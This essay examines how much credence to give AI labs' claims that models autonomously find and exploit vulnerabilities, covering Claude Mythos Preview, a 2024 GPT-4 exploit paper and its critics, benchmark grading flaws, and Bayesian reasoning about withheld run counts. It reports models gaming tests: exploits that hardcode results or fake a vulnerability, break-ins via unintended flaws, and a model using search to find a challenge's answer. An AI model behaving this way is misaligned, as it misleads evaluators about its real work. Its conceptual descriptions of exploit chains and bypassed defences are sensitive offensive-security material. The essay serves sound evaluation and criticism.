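# How much weight to give AI exploit claims when the code and prompts are not released

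## What an exploit claim asserts and what may be withheld

A software vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone do what a program should forbid, such as reading another user's files or running commands on someone else's computer. An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to reach a stated goal. Skilled people used to find vulnerabilities and write exploits with help from tools such as fuzzers, which feed random input to software and watch for failures. Large language models now do a good deal of this work, and the companies that build them announce the results.

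Such announcements tend to describe a few successes in detail and leave out much of the rest. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model, had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws it had found had not yet been patched, so the post described many of them only in general terms, without naming the software. How much to believe a report like this depends on which claim is being judged, because finding a flaw is very different from using it to attack a computer.

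### From a missing check to a working attack

Writers divide the work in different ways. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes the ability to discover a vulnerability from the ability to develop an exploit for it, and weighs the evidence for each separately. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, written for the security company AISLE, distinguishes scanning a large body of code for places worth examining, detecting what is wrong there, sorting real findings from false ones, patching, and constructing an exploit. An even finer division is useful here, and an invented bug will help illustrate it.

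Suppose a theatre's ticket scanner runs software that reserves memory for a 64-character name, then copies in the name on each ticket without checking its length. The software has three thousand files, so a person or program looking for flaws must first choose where to look. The file that reads strangers' tickets is a more promising place to start than the one that draws the theatre's logo. The next step is detection, which means reading that file and recognising that a check is missing. The finder must then confirm that the flaw can be reached, since another part of the software may already reject tickets with long names. The last step is to judge severity by asking who could use the flaw and what for. A flaw that any ticket holder can reach is worse than one that only the manager can reach.

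Now someone presents a ticket with a very long name, and the scanner crashes because the surplus characters have overwritten neighbouring memory with nonsense. The ticket is a proof of concept, which demonstrates that someone can trigger the flaw, but it may only delay the queue. To do more than crash the scanner, an attacker has to control what gets overwritten and with what, which may be impossible if the neighbouring memory holds nothing useful. An attacker who manages this still faces mitigations, the general defences that make flaws harder to exploit. Memory randomisation moves the program's contents to new addresses at every start, so the attacker does not know which address to target. A sandbox isolates the program from the rest of the machine, so a hijacked scanner still cannot open the box-office accounts. Getting past these defences often takes a second or third vulnerability.

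Test results also show fewer successes at the later stages of an exploit. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch for each. They scored 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The eight models then on public release routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, and only on one bug. Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs but not on the other 23, even with the patches to work from.

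A crash is weak evidence of an exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept establishes only that a bug is reproducible or reachable. For example, in Anthropic's April post, Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that Mythos Preview found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs apart from another's. They judged it easy to crash the host machine with this flaw, but the model could not produce a functional exploit.

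### Six claims in one sentence

"The model autonomously found and exploited a vulnerability" contains at least six claims, and most of them can fail separately.

The first is that the bug is real. An exploit that runs does not always prove this. *PoC-Gym* (2026) tested exploits that language models wrote for 20 CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) in Java programs. Many candidates looked valid when they ran, and only a trace of the execution showed which had reached the vulnerable code. Some of the failures hardcoded a result or simulated a vulnerability. *Ulysses* (2026) reports the same difficulty in telling whether exploits for web applications triggered the flaw. An exploit can also succeed through the wrong flaw. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known vulnerabilities, Cheng and colleagues count 226 tasks on which Mythos Preview broke in and captured the secret string that marks success.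 It used the intended vulnerability in only 157 of them.

It also matters whether the vulnerability was already public. A zero-day is not yet publicly known, while an N-day has been disclosed but not patched everywhere. A model may have seen an N-day in its training data, or may simply read the patch, as the models in ExploitBench could. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model cannot find a zero-day by recalling it from memory. That seems right, though a new bug can closely resemble an old one.

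A third claim, which is not always explicit in announcements, is that the exploit works on a system with its normal defences. Anthropic said that some of Claude's earlier Firefox exploits worked only in a test environment from which it had removed security features, including the sandbox. ExploitBench leaves V8's defences on, while ExploitGym's standard setting turns the mitigations off, so scores on the two benchmarks measure different achievements.

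Saying that a model built an exploit "autonomously" means claiming that no person helped. Carlini and colleagues use "fully autonomously" to mean that no human took part in the discovery or the exploitation after the initial request. This definition is clear but narrower than a casual reader might assume, because people still picked the project, wrote the request and decided which results to describe. The same post also describes work on browser exploits in which the model produced the first version alone and staff then worked with it to make the attack more severe.

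The fifth claim is about how much credit the model deserves relative to its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, chooses its targets, repeats runs and checks results. Anthropic's scaffold had the model rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, set a separate copy to work on each file, and used a final copy to filter the reports. If another model would have done as well inside the same scaffold, most of the credit belongs to the scaffold. Lee and Brumley found a small example of a scaffold affecting the result. In their shared basic setup, GPT-5.5 stopped just short of running its own code on the one bug where it had success, but it managed to run the code when used inside its developer's command-line tool.

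Frequency is the last part of an exploit claim, and the part where a true sentence can most easily mislead. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on about 3,300 lines of code from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model found a flaw he already knew about in 8 runs, saw no bug in 66 and raised false alarms in 28. (The published figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) Given about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw once in 100 runs, but its other reports included a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about. "AI finds zero-day in Linux" would have been accurate, and so is his estimate of roughly one useful signal to fifty pieces of noise, but readers know that ratio only because he published it.

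### What a laboratory can keep back

Laboratories can withhold six kinds of material, and each would let an outsider check something different.

| Item | What an outsider could check with it | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit code | That the bug is real and the exploit works on a normally defended system; also whether anyone had reported the bug before | Who or what wrote the code, and after how many attempts |
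| Prompts | Whether the instructions contained hints | Whether people stepped in later |
| Scaffold | How much the surrounding software contributed, by running a different model in it | How often the original model succeeds |
| Transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did) | Whether a person stepped in, and whether the model looked up a known bug or cheated | Whether the run was typical |
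| Failed runs | How often the model succeeds | Whether the reported successes are genuine |
| The model | How well it does in fresh trials on targets of the outsider's choosing, including trials with other scaffolds | Whether the announced examples came about as described |

Sceptics usually ask for the exploit code first. With it, they could settle whether the bug is real and whether the exploit works against normal defences, and they could partly assess novelty. They would learn almost nothing about how much humans helped, what the scaffold contributed or how often the AI succeeds.

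Some researchers publish their material in full. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had agents built on two commercial models write more than 40 exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter, under six sets of defences and goals. He also published code to repeat the experiment. heise online's *AI and Security* contrasted this with "Trust me, bro" reports about Chinese attackers' supposed use of AI. Another option is to show the material to a few outsiders. Lee and Brumley released their code and the transcripts of the public models. For Mythos Preview, Cheng and colleagues report that Anthropic ran the trials itself and gave the results and transcripts to the two benchmark authors, who verified them. Everyone else has to trust that check, but it is much better than none.

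### Why exploits stay secret and run counts need not

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the maintainers privately and publishes details only after a fix or a deadline. The delay matters because a published exploit helps anyone who wants to attack unpatched machines, and before a patch exists, every machine running the software is unpatched. The backlog of AI-found bugs makes this a serious concern. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Publishing working exploits for the others to satisfy sceptics would do more harm than good.

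But this justification is temporary, and the period it covers is getting shorter. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027, and generally delays the release of full technical details until 30 days after a patch. Both organisations reason that another party with a similar model may well find the same bug, so secrecy protects users less than it did, though Project Zero still sees some short-term value in the delay. A laboratory that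 withholds an exploit long after the patch is released needs some other reason.

The reasons for withholding exploit details don't extend to run counts. Willis (2025), announcing an earlier Project Zero trial, said the team would withhold information that would materially help someone discover a flaw. Within about a week of reporting one, the team would name the vendor and product and give the dates, but keep back technical details and proof-of-concept code. If a team can name a product with an unfixed flaw, it can surely disclose that one attempt in four hundred succeeded. Anthropic has already published such a count. Carlini and colleagues say their search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total.

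Attackers can use a published success rate to plan their budget, which is some reason to withhold it if they can use the model, but very little if they cannot. A laboratory may also want to hide its failure rate from competitors, but that is a commercial reason and does not protect people running unpatched software. Prompts and scaffolds are a harder case than counts, because someone with a comparable model could reuse them.

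### How far evidence should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a convenient form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

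Suppose a model succeeds at some kind of exploit in either 50% or 2% of its attempts, and a reader gives the higher rate a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The laboratory shows one working exploit. If it made a single attempt, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.02 = 25, so the odds become 25 to 4 and the probability rises to 86%. If it made a hundred attempts and would have shown any success, it was almost certain to have one to show at the higher rate, but at the lower rate the probability was still 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.15, and the probability rises only from 20% to 22%. The exploit is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of attempts.

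A likelihood ratio depends on the claim being tested. An exploit picked from a hundred attempts is little evidence of how often the model succeeds, but it is strong evidence that the model can write such an exploit at all, provided that the exploit is genuine and nobody helped the model.

A responsible laboratory withholds an exploit for an unpatched flaw whether its model is excellent or mediocre, so missing code should hardly change a reader's estimate of the model's ability. Missing run counts should lower that estimate somewhat, because a laboratory whose model succeeded most of the time would have more reason to publish them than one whose model had a poor success rate. The reduction should be modest, since haste or commercial caution could also explain the omission.

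## A research paper without its prompts or code: GPT-4 and fifteen known vulnerabilities

An early dispute over withheld evidence concerned OpenAI's GPT-4. Newer systems overtook that model long ago, so the dispute has no bearing on what current AI can do. It is still a useful case because the vulnerabilities were already public, which made the usual reason for secrecy weak, and a critic explained in detail which questions the missing material left open.

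### The experiment

In April 2024, Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that GPT-4 could exploit most of 15 known vulnerabilities by itself. These included flaws in websites, in a Python package and in software that manages containers, the sealed-off environments in which many programs run. All were N-days (the paper calls them one-day vulnerabilities), and the researchers attacked only copies they set up themselves.

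GPT-4 worked as an agent, which means that a scaffold let it choose an action, see the result and choose again. Its tools included a command line and web search. According to Kang in The Register, the scaffold consisted of only 91 lines of code and a prompt of 1,056 tokens, or roughly 800 words.

The GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) when given their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. GPT-3.5, eight openly available models and two open-source vulnerability scanners exploited none. The researchers had no access to GPT-4's main rivals, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, and suggested that exploitation might be an emergent capability, one that appears in a stronger model with no sign of it in weaker ones.

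The researchers published a general description of the agent but not its prompts, its code or the model's outputs. OpenAI had seen the findings before publication and asked them not to release the prompts, though the researchers offered to supply these on request. They added that other machine-learning papers also hold back details for ethical reasons. These reasons explain the missing prompts but are a poor explanation for the missing outputs. The researchers had faced the same problem with another group's work. That group's agent had apparently done much worse than theirs, and they wrote that the difference was hard to understand because the group had not released the agent's details. They guessed that the prompt was the cause.

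### Rohlf's objections

Later that month the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a critique, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). He noted that the paper's diagram of the agent shows it could search the web. He ran his own search and found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. The official CVE entries linked to these exploits, most of which were only a few lines long. GPT-4 might therefore have found and run other people's exploits, which is useful automation but a much smaller achievement than writing an exploit from a description. Kang's comments make this more plausible, since The Register reports that the agents could follow links in CVE descriptions.

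Fang and colleagues guarded against memorisation by including 11 vulnerabilities, out of the 15, that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The agent exploited 9 of those 11, but it could still have looked them up online. ProjectDiscovery's *Oh My Rogue Agent* describes a newer model that was left with a search tool during a test and used it to find the answer to the original public challenge.

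The drop from 87% to 7% when the CVE description is removed does not settle the matter either. The description tells an agent where the flaw is and what kind it is, which would help it write an exploit, but it also provides a name to search for. Removing the description takes away both kinds of help, so one would expect a drop of about this size whether the agent wrote its exploits or found them by searching.

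The paper's claim about GPT-4 has some support. If the other nine models had the same tools, they also had access to public exploits and still failed, so GPT-4 contributed something, even if only the ability to find and adapt an exploit. GPT-4 also succeeded on 13 bugs, and Rohlf found public exploits for only 11, so at least two successes were on bugs for which Rohlf found none. One of these may be a timing attack on online shops, which required the agent to place a test order and then write and run a program. But researchers had described that attack in 2017, so it may have been in GPT-4's training data.

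Rohlf also thought the sample was unrepresentative. Thousands of CVEs are published every year, and these 15 were mostly familiar kinds of web flaw. The authors included only flaws they could reproduce, which ruled out those with vague descriptions and those in software that is hard to install. Flaws that are easy for researchers to reproduce are probably also easier for an agent to exploit.

Rohlf then tried what he considered a fairer test, giving GPT-4 only the CVE description of the flaw in the container software. It failed, which he attributes to a detail that is in the public exploits but not in the description. Fang and colleagues' agent did exploit this flaw. It may have learned the detail from a public exploit or by experimenting on the target, which GPT-4 apparently had no chance to do in Rohlf's test. Rohlf tried only one bug and gives neither the number of attempts nor the model's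 output, so his evidence has some of the same weaknesses as theirs.

Rohlf showed that the agent could have retrieved its exploits but not that it did, so the flat "No" in his title goes further than his evidence. The model's outputs would probably have settled the question by showing which pages the agent opened before each success. Rohlf argued that releasing the material would put nobody at risk. This seems right for outputs about flaws with public exploits, but it is less clear for reusable prompts.

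### The nearest thing to a reply

The authors do not seem to have answered Rohlf directly, but a follow-up from the same group addresses his main objection. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) say they manually ensured that their agents did not look up the vulnerabilities, whether through search engines or by other means. They tested the agents on 14 web flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and read the agents' records to confirm each success. "Zero-day" in the title means only that nobody told the agents about the flaws, which were all already in the CVE catalogue.

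A team of GPT-4 agents, with one planning and others specialising in particular kinds of flaw, exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts. The researchers also reran the 2024 agent with a description of each flaw and the address of the vulnerable page, and it exploited roughly three quarters. Without that help, its success rate was about half the team's. If the ban on searching also applied to the 2024 agent, the rerun is the best evidence that the original result was more than retrieval. It is unclear whether the ban did apply, because the paper states it in a passage about the new specialist agents.

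Four vulnerabilities appear in both studies. One is in alf.io, a ticket-reservation system, and exploiting it takes little more than a request to the right address. The 2024 agent had the vulnerability's description and succeeded. The later team worked without the description and never found the address, because the website didn't mention it. This fits the authors' view that discovery was the harder part, and shows how little work exploitation could involve once an agent had the description.

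The group again withheld its code and prompts at OpenAI's request. This mattered more than before because the researchers had adapted the prompts for each vulnerability to include necessary information, such as a user account. Providing a login is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check whether the prompts also contained hints.

### How much 13 out of 15 can show

Fifteen is a small number of tests, and the uncertainty that comes from this is easy to calculate. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a success rate, contains every true rate p that satisfies

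|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of tests. The square root is the typical distance between the observed and true rates in a sample of that size. For 13 successes in 15 tests, the interval runs from about 62% to 96%. For one success in 15, it runs from about 1% to 30%. The intervals are far apart, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference that the descriptions made.

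Results from such small sets can also change a lot when the set changes. IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024) quotes the first version of the follow-up paper, in which the team of agents exploited 53% of 15 vulnerabilities. In the published version, the team exploited 42% of 14.

The interval is valid only if the 15 flaws resemble a random draw from the population a reader cares about, but the researchers chose them partly because they were reproducible. The interval also doesn't account for web search, which may have let the agent copy public exploits instead of writing its own. Suppose the researchers had tested 1,500 vulnerabilities and recorded 1,300 successes. The interval would shrink to about 85% to 88%, but if the agent had been copying public exploits, the study would only have measured very precisely how often it could copy them.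 Testing the original 15 with web search turned off would have provided more evidence of GPT-4's ability to write exploits than testing another thousand with it on.

The 87% must count a vulnerability as exploited if any of several runs worked, because only about 40% of runs succeeded. The Register puts the cost of a successful exploit at $8.80, and Zhu and colleagues put the cost of one run of the same agent at $3.52, which is 40% of $8.80. Counting any success is a fair way to measure danger, since an attacker can often try again, but a reader could easily take the figure to mean that GPT-4 succeeded 87% of the time.

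### A successor that outsiders can check

The same group later released a test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), with its tasks and code. It covers 40 critical vulnerabilities in open-source web applications, selected from the CVEs published between May 1 and June 14, 2024. For each vulnerability, the group supplied a working copy of the affected software and a reference exploit proving that an attack was possible, which took 5 to 24 hours per vulnerability. An automatic grader checks whether the agent has achieved any of eight results, such as altering the database or logging in as the administrator.

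The best agents using GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, exploited up to 13% of the flaws, according to the paper's abstract. The results section gives 25% for trials with a description, but *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists 12.5% for the same trials in a table of published scores. These results suggest that GPT-4's success in 2024 would not have carried over to a larger and more severe set of flaws, but they don't refute the 87% figure, because the model and the vulnerabilities were different.

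CVE-Bench also uses the agents' logs to explain an odd result. One agent did better without descriptions than with them, and the logs showed that it had been breaking in through easier flaws than the intended ones. Readers of the 2024 paper had no records of this kind.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found two faults in CVE-Bench's grading, which they describe in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a paper that shares several authors with CVE-Bench. For one kind of attack, the grader recorded a success when a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. They estimate that this inflated performance by 32.5%. For another, the agent was supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but it could pass by contacting the server directly. Success rates fell by 10% once they fixed this. Errors like these in the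 2024 study would have been much harder for anyone outside the group to find.

Scores have since risen a great deal. *CyberEvolver* lists a result of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but this was on version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, which predates the grading fixes, so some of the successes may be spurious. OpenAI used the same version for GPT-5.5, running 34 of the 40 tasks without a description of the flaw or the application's source code, and reported slightly better results than for its earlier models. Models have also progressed beyond web applications. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches, and models have exploited known flaws on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

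These newer AI agents can therefore exploit known vulnerabilities. Their success is not evidence of how GPT-4 got its 13 exploits in 2024, and determining that still requires outputs that the authors did not publish.

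## Curated examples in a laboratory's announcement

The GPT-4 researchers studied flaws that were already public, but hardly any of the flaws Anthropic had found were patched when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected companies early access so they could fix their software. The company said that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and that AI could now find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. To support these broad claims, Carlini and colleagues explained three named zero-days in detail and described others more vaguely.

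### How far each bug went

The oldest of the three is a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When parts of a transmission go missing, the receiving computer tells the sender which parts arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but didn't check the start, which is normally harmless. Mythos Preview then found a second mistake, which could make the system write to a list entry it had just deleted. Triggering it seemed to require a number that was both below one value and above a higher one. Because the start wasn't checked, an attacker could send a number so extreme that the computer got both comparisons wrong. A stranger could use this to repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic. As far as Anthropic reports, the attacker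 could not steal data or run code.

The second bug is in FFmpeg, which many large services use to process video. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no section". If a frame has enough sections, a real one gets that number, and the program writes a few bytes outside the memory it reserved. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. Anthropic says every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it since then. Carlini and colleagues say the bug is not of critical severity and would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

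Only the third bug, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system catalogued as CVE-2026-4747, led to a full takeover. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copied data from incoming requests into a space too small to hold it, much as the ticket scanner did with long names. Anthropic says the model scanned hundreds of files over several hours and then produced an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a machine running the server.

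Two common defences happened not to protect against this bug. The first is a stack canary, a secret value next to the reserved space that reveals when data has overflowed. FreeBSD's build settings added canaries only to functions that handle arrays of characters, and the programmer had declared this space as an array of numbers. The second is memory randomisation. FreeBSD loads its kernel at the same address every time, so an attacker doesn't have to discover where anything is. The server did reject requests that lacked a valid identifier, but the model found a way to work one out. The attack was also too large for the available space, so the model had to split it into smaller pieces. These steps took skill, but they are not evidence that the model can get past a canary or memory randomisation.

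Carlini and colleagues admit that if they had only read the code, they might have dismissed the bug as unexploitable because they would have expected a canary. This is a good argument for having a model attempt exploits when deciding which bugs to fix first. They also say that every exploit in the post worked on a fully hardened system with all defences enabled. For FreeBSD this is accurate but unimpressive, since the relevant defences were absent. The claim is harder to reconcile with their remark that the Linux exploits later in the post need a permission that is off by default and that most hardened machines disable. The post's Firefox trials also ran without the browser's sandbox.

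Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that the ability that worried Anthropic most was the model's capacity to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks and combine them into complete attacks. The three bugs are poor evidence of that ability. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg bugs lead only to a crash, and the FreeBSD takeover relies mainly on one serious flaw. Better evidence came from the Linux exploits and from work that Anthropic could not yet describe, including nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two to four flaws in the Linux kernel.

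### How Anthropic chose what to show

The published examples were selected in several steps. Anthropic ranked the model's findings by severity, had contractors validate the most severe ones, and then reported those to maintainers. It would describe in detail only the few that already had patches. From these, Carlini and colleagues picked bugs they considered particularly interesting.

These filters bias the examples in different directions. Anthropic sent out the most severe bugs first, so the patched ones were probably more severe than the average finding. Choosing interesting bugs also favours impressive ones. But most of the exploits could not be discussed until the bugs were patched, and Carlini and colleagues say the ones they could discuss were the simplest and easiest, and did not test the model's limits. A bug can be both severe and simple to exploit, as the FreeBSD one was, so Anthropic's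 examples could make the typical finding look more serious than it was and the best exploits look less sophisticated than they were. Any company can claim that its unreleased work is better than what it has shown, and in April no outsider could confirm this.

The choice of software could also make the results understate or overstate the model's ability. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors in heavily audited programs, partly because the easy bugs in such programs have already been found and partly because automatic tools can confirm memory errors. A model that finds new bugs in OpenBSD might find many more in software that few people have checked. But OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD are open-source projects whose code the model has probably seen in training, and it might do worse on unfamiliar proprietary software. Anthropic says it also found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating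 systems after having the model reconstruct their source code, but in April it could not name any of them.

Anthropic described its selection most clearly for Linux N-days. It gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws reported in 2024 and 2025, and asked which might be exploitable. The model chose 40. Anthropic then asked it to exploit each one to give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. Carlini and colleagues wrote up the two exploits they thought best demonstrated the model's abilities. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

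The counts take only a few sentences, but they are much better evidence of how often the model succeeds than the two write-ups, which fill pages. "More than half" of 40 means at least 21, and the 95% Wilson interval for 21 successes in 40 runs from about 38% to 67%. That is the success rate on flaws the model had already judged promising. The successes are at least 21% of the original 100. Either figure is enough to reject the idea that Anthropic found two lucky exploits among a mass of failures.

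The possibility that the model remembered published exploits is a bigger worry here than luck. Carlini and colleagues report that it referred to published exploit walkthroughs for a few known Linux flaws. They don't think this explains the two exploits they describe, because the model wrote similarly sophisticated ones for new flaws, but they couldn't publish those. A later Anthropic study addressed the problem more directly by using flaws in Firefox and Windows that became public after the models' training data ended, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Besides the eight Firefox exploits, The Decoder reports eight chains for gaining higher privileges from a test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, for which the model had no source code. Since memory of those flaws could not have helped, it is probably not the main explanation for the Linux results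 either.

The thousand OpenBSD runs cost under $20,000 in total. The remote crash was their most critical result, and they also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Someone who saw only the $50 figure would badly underestimate the cost of the search. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

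### "Fully autonomously" and "worked with"

Anthropic makes its strongest claim about autonomy in the FreeBSD example, where it says the only human contribution was the initial request. The request was little more than an instruction to look for bugs and write exploits, so that Anthropic could report the most severe ones. If this account is accurate, the model chose the bug, noticed the missing defences and built the whole attack.

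Carlini and colleagues describe the browser exploits differently, as partly joint work between staff and the model. They write that the model "fully autonomously" discovered ways to read and write forbidden memory in several browsers and combined them into a first exploit, and that "we worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity". In one case, the resulting exploit let a malicious site read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. In another, staff and the model added two more exploits to produce a web page that could write directly to the operating system's kernel when someone visited it.

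The most alarming browser attacks were therefore joint work between the model and staff. The staff's contribution could have been anything from telling the model to keep going to supplying the idea that made the attack possible. The post's opening summary says that Mythos Preview "wrote" a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped two sandboxes, but it doesn't say whether staff helped with it. A reader who saw only the summary would probably give the model all the credit.

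Exploits that staff and the model developed together are fair evidence of what a skilled attacker working with the same model could do, but weak evidence of what a novice could do. For novices, the relevant evidence is Anthropic's report that engineers with no formal security training asked for a remote exploit in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning. This is an anecdote, and Carlini and colleagues do not say how many engineers tried it or how often they had no working exploit by morning.

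### One success in a thousand attempts

Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 attempts, tells nobody how many it made, and publishes a single success. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of having at least one success to publish is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries, the chance of getting at least one success to showcase from 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that nearly always succeeds is practically certain to produce one, so a showcased success favors the better model by a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the laboratory had the better model should raise that to only about 28%.

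The result depends heavily on how bad the alternative is:

| Success rate of the weaker model | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts | Likelihood ratio in favour of a model that nearly always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 100 |

One success in 1,000 attempts is good evidence that a model's success rate is not far below 1 in 1,000, but almost no evidence about how far above that it might be. Outsiders who don't know the number of attempts can't work out this lower bound. Further examples help. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would succeed three or more times in 1,000 attempts only about 8% of the time, so the likelihood ratio rises from 1.6 for at least one success to about 12 for at least three.

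The OpenBSD search resembles this calculation, except that each copy of the model concentrated on a different file, so the thousand runs were not a thousand attempts at the same task. The model might spot the 27-year-old bug every time it reads the right file, in which case the other runs found nothing as serious because their files contained nothing as serious. It might also miss the bug nine times out of ten. Running it repeatedly on that file would show how often it finds the bug, as Heelan's 100 runs did for o3 and a known Linux flaw.

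Against this calculation, defenders of showcases can fairly say that a single genuine, unaided example refutes the belief that AI cannot write a remote takeover of FreeBSD, however many attempts the laboratory made. Many people doubted that AI could do hacking like this at all, and for them a showcase was the right kind of evidence, as long as they trusted Anthropic's account of how the exploit was produced.

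A model that usually fails can also be dangerous if attempts are cheap. The OpenBSD runs cost less than $20 each on average. At that price, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would cost about $20,000 per success, and about $60,000 would buy a 95% chance of at least one success. Many criminal groups and governments could afford this.

This reply depends on an attacker being able to recognise a success without much work. For memory errors, a tool can detect the faulty access automatically, and an attacker can test a takeover exploit by checking whether it gives control of the machine. The 999 failures then use computing time but hardly any human attention. Logic flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, are harder to check because the program does nothing that an automatic tool would recognise as forbidden. Carlini and colleagues say that they no longer have a near-perfect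 check for such bugs. With a success rate of one in a thousand, somebody might have to read hundreds of plausible but false reports to find the real one.

### Newport's rule and Schneier's highlight reel

Sceptics responded quickly to the April announcement. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that language models had been finding and exploiting flaws for years, that Mythos Preview was only a modest improvement, and that outside checks had been unimpressive. He concludes that people should "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until someone can verify them independently.

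Newport does not follow this rule himself. To show that the ability was old, he cites Anthropic's statement that its earlier Opus 4.6 model had found over 500 zero-days. To show that the improvement was modest, he cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a security benchmark where Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He also cites the 87% from the GPT-4 paper, which he wrongly attributes to IBM. Without these unverified claims, he would have little basis for calling Mythos Preview an incremental step.

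Newport also cites fewer independent checks than it seems. He lists the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Stanislav Fort of AISLE as separate sources, but a reader commented that the head of Hugging Face was only quoting Fort's experiment. Fortune (2026) notes that AISLE's researchers gave small models pieces of code that the researchers already knew contained the bugs. This tests detection after someone else has done the searching, so it is not evidence that a small model could have searched FreeBSD or written the exploit. Newport also repeats a researcher's objection that the Firefox attack required disabled security features. The objection is correct, but it does not apply to the FreeBSD takeover.

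The UK government's AI Security Institute soon ran an outside test of the model itself. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up over previous frontier models and described significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. This is evidence against Newport's suggestion that the model might be a version of Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. The evaluation doesn't justify the most frightened coverage either, since Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

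Newport's rule is flawed because it treats all of a company's claims alike. Some would be foolish to invent, such as the FreeBSD bug. Anthropic named it and published a technical explanation that FreeBSD's developers could compare with their own code, so a false account would have been exposed within days. Other claims go against the company's interest. Carlini and colleagues volunteered that the FFmpeg bug was hard to exploit and that the model had failed to exploit any of the remotely triggerable flaws it found in Linux. A company that wanted only to exaggerate would have left these out. The rule works much better for statements that outsiders could not check in April, such as the quality of the hidden exploits, and for success rates that a reader might infer from a handful of examples.

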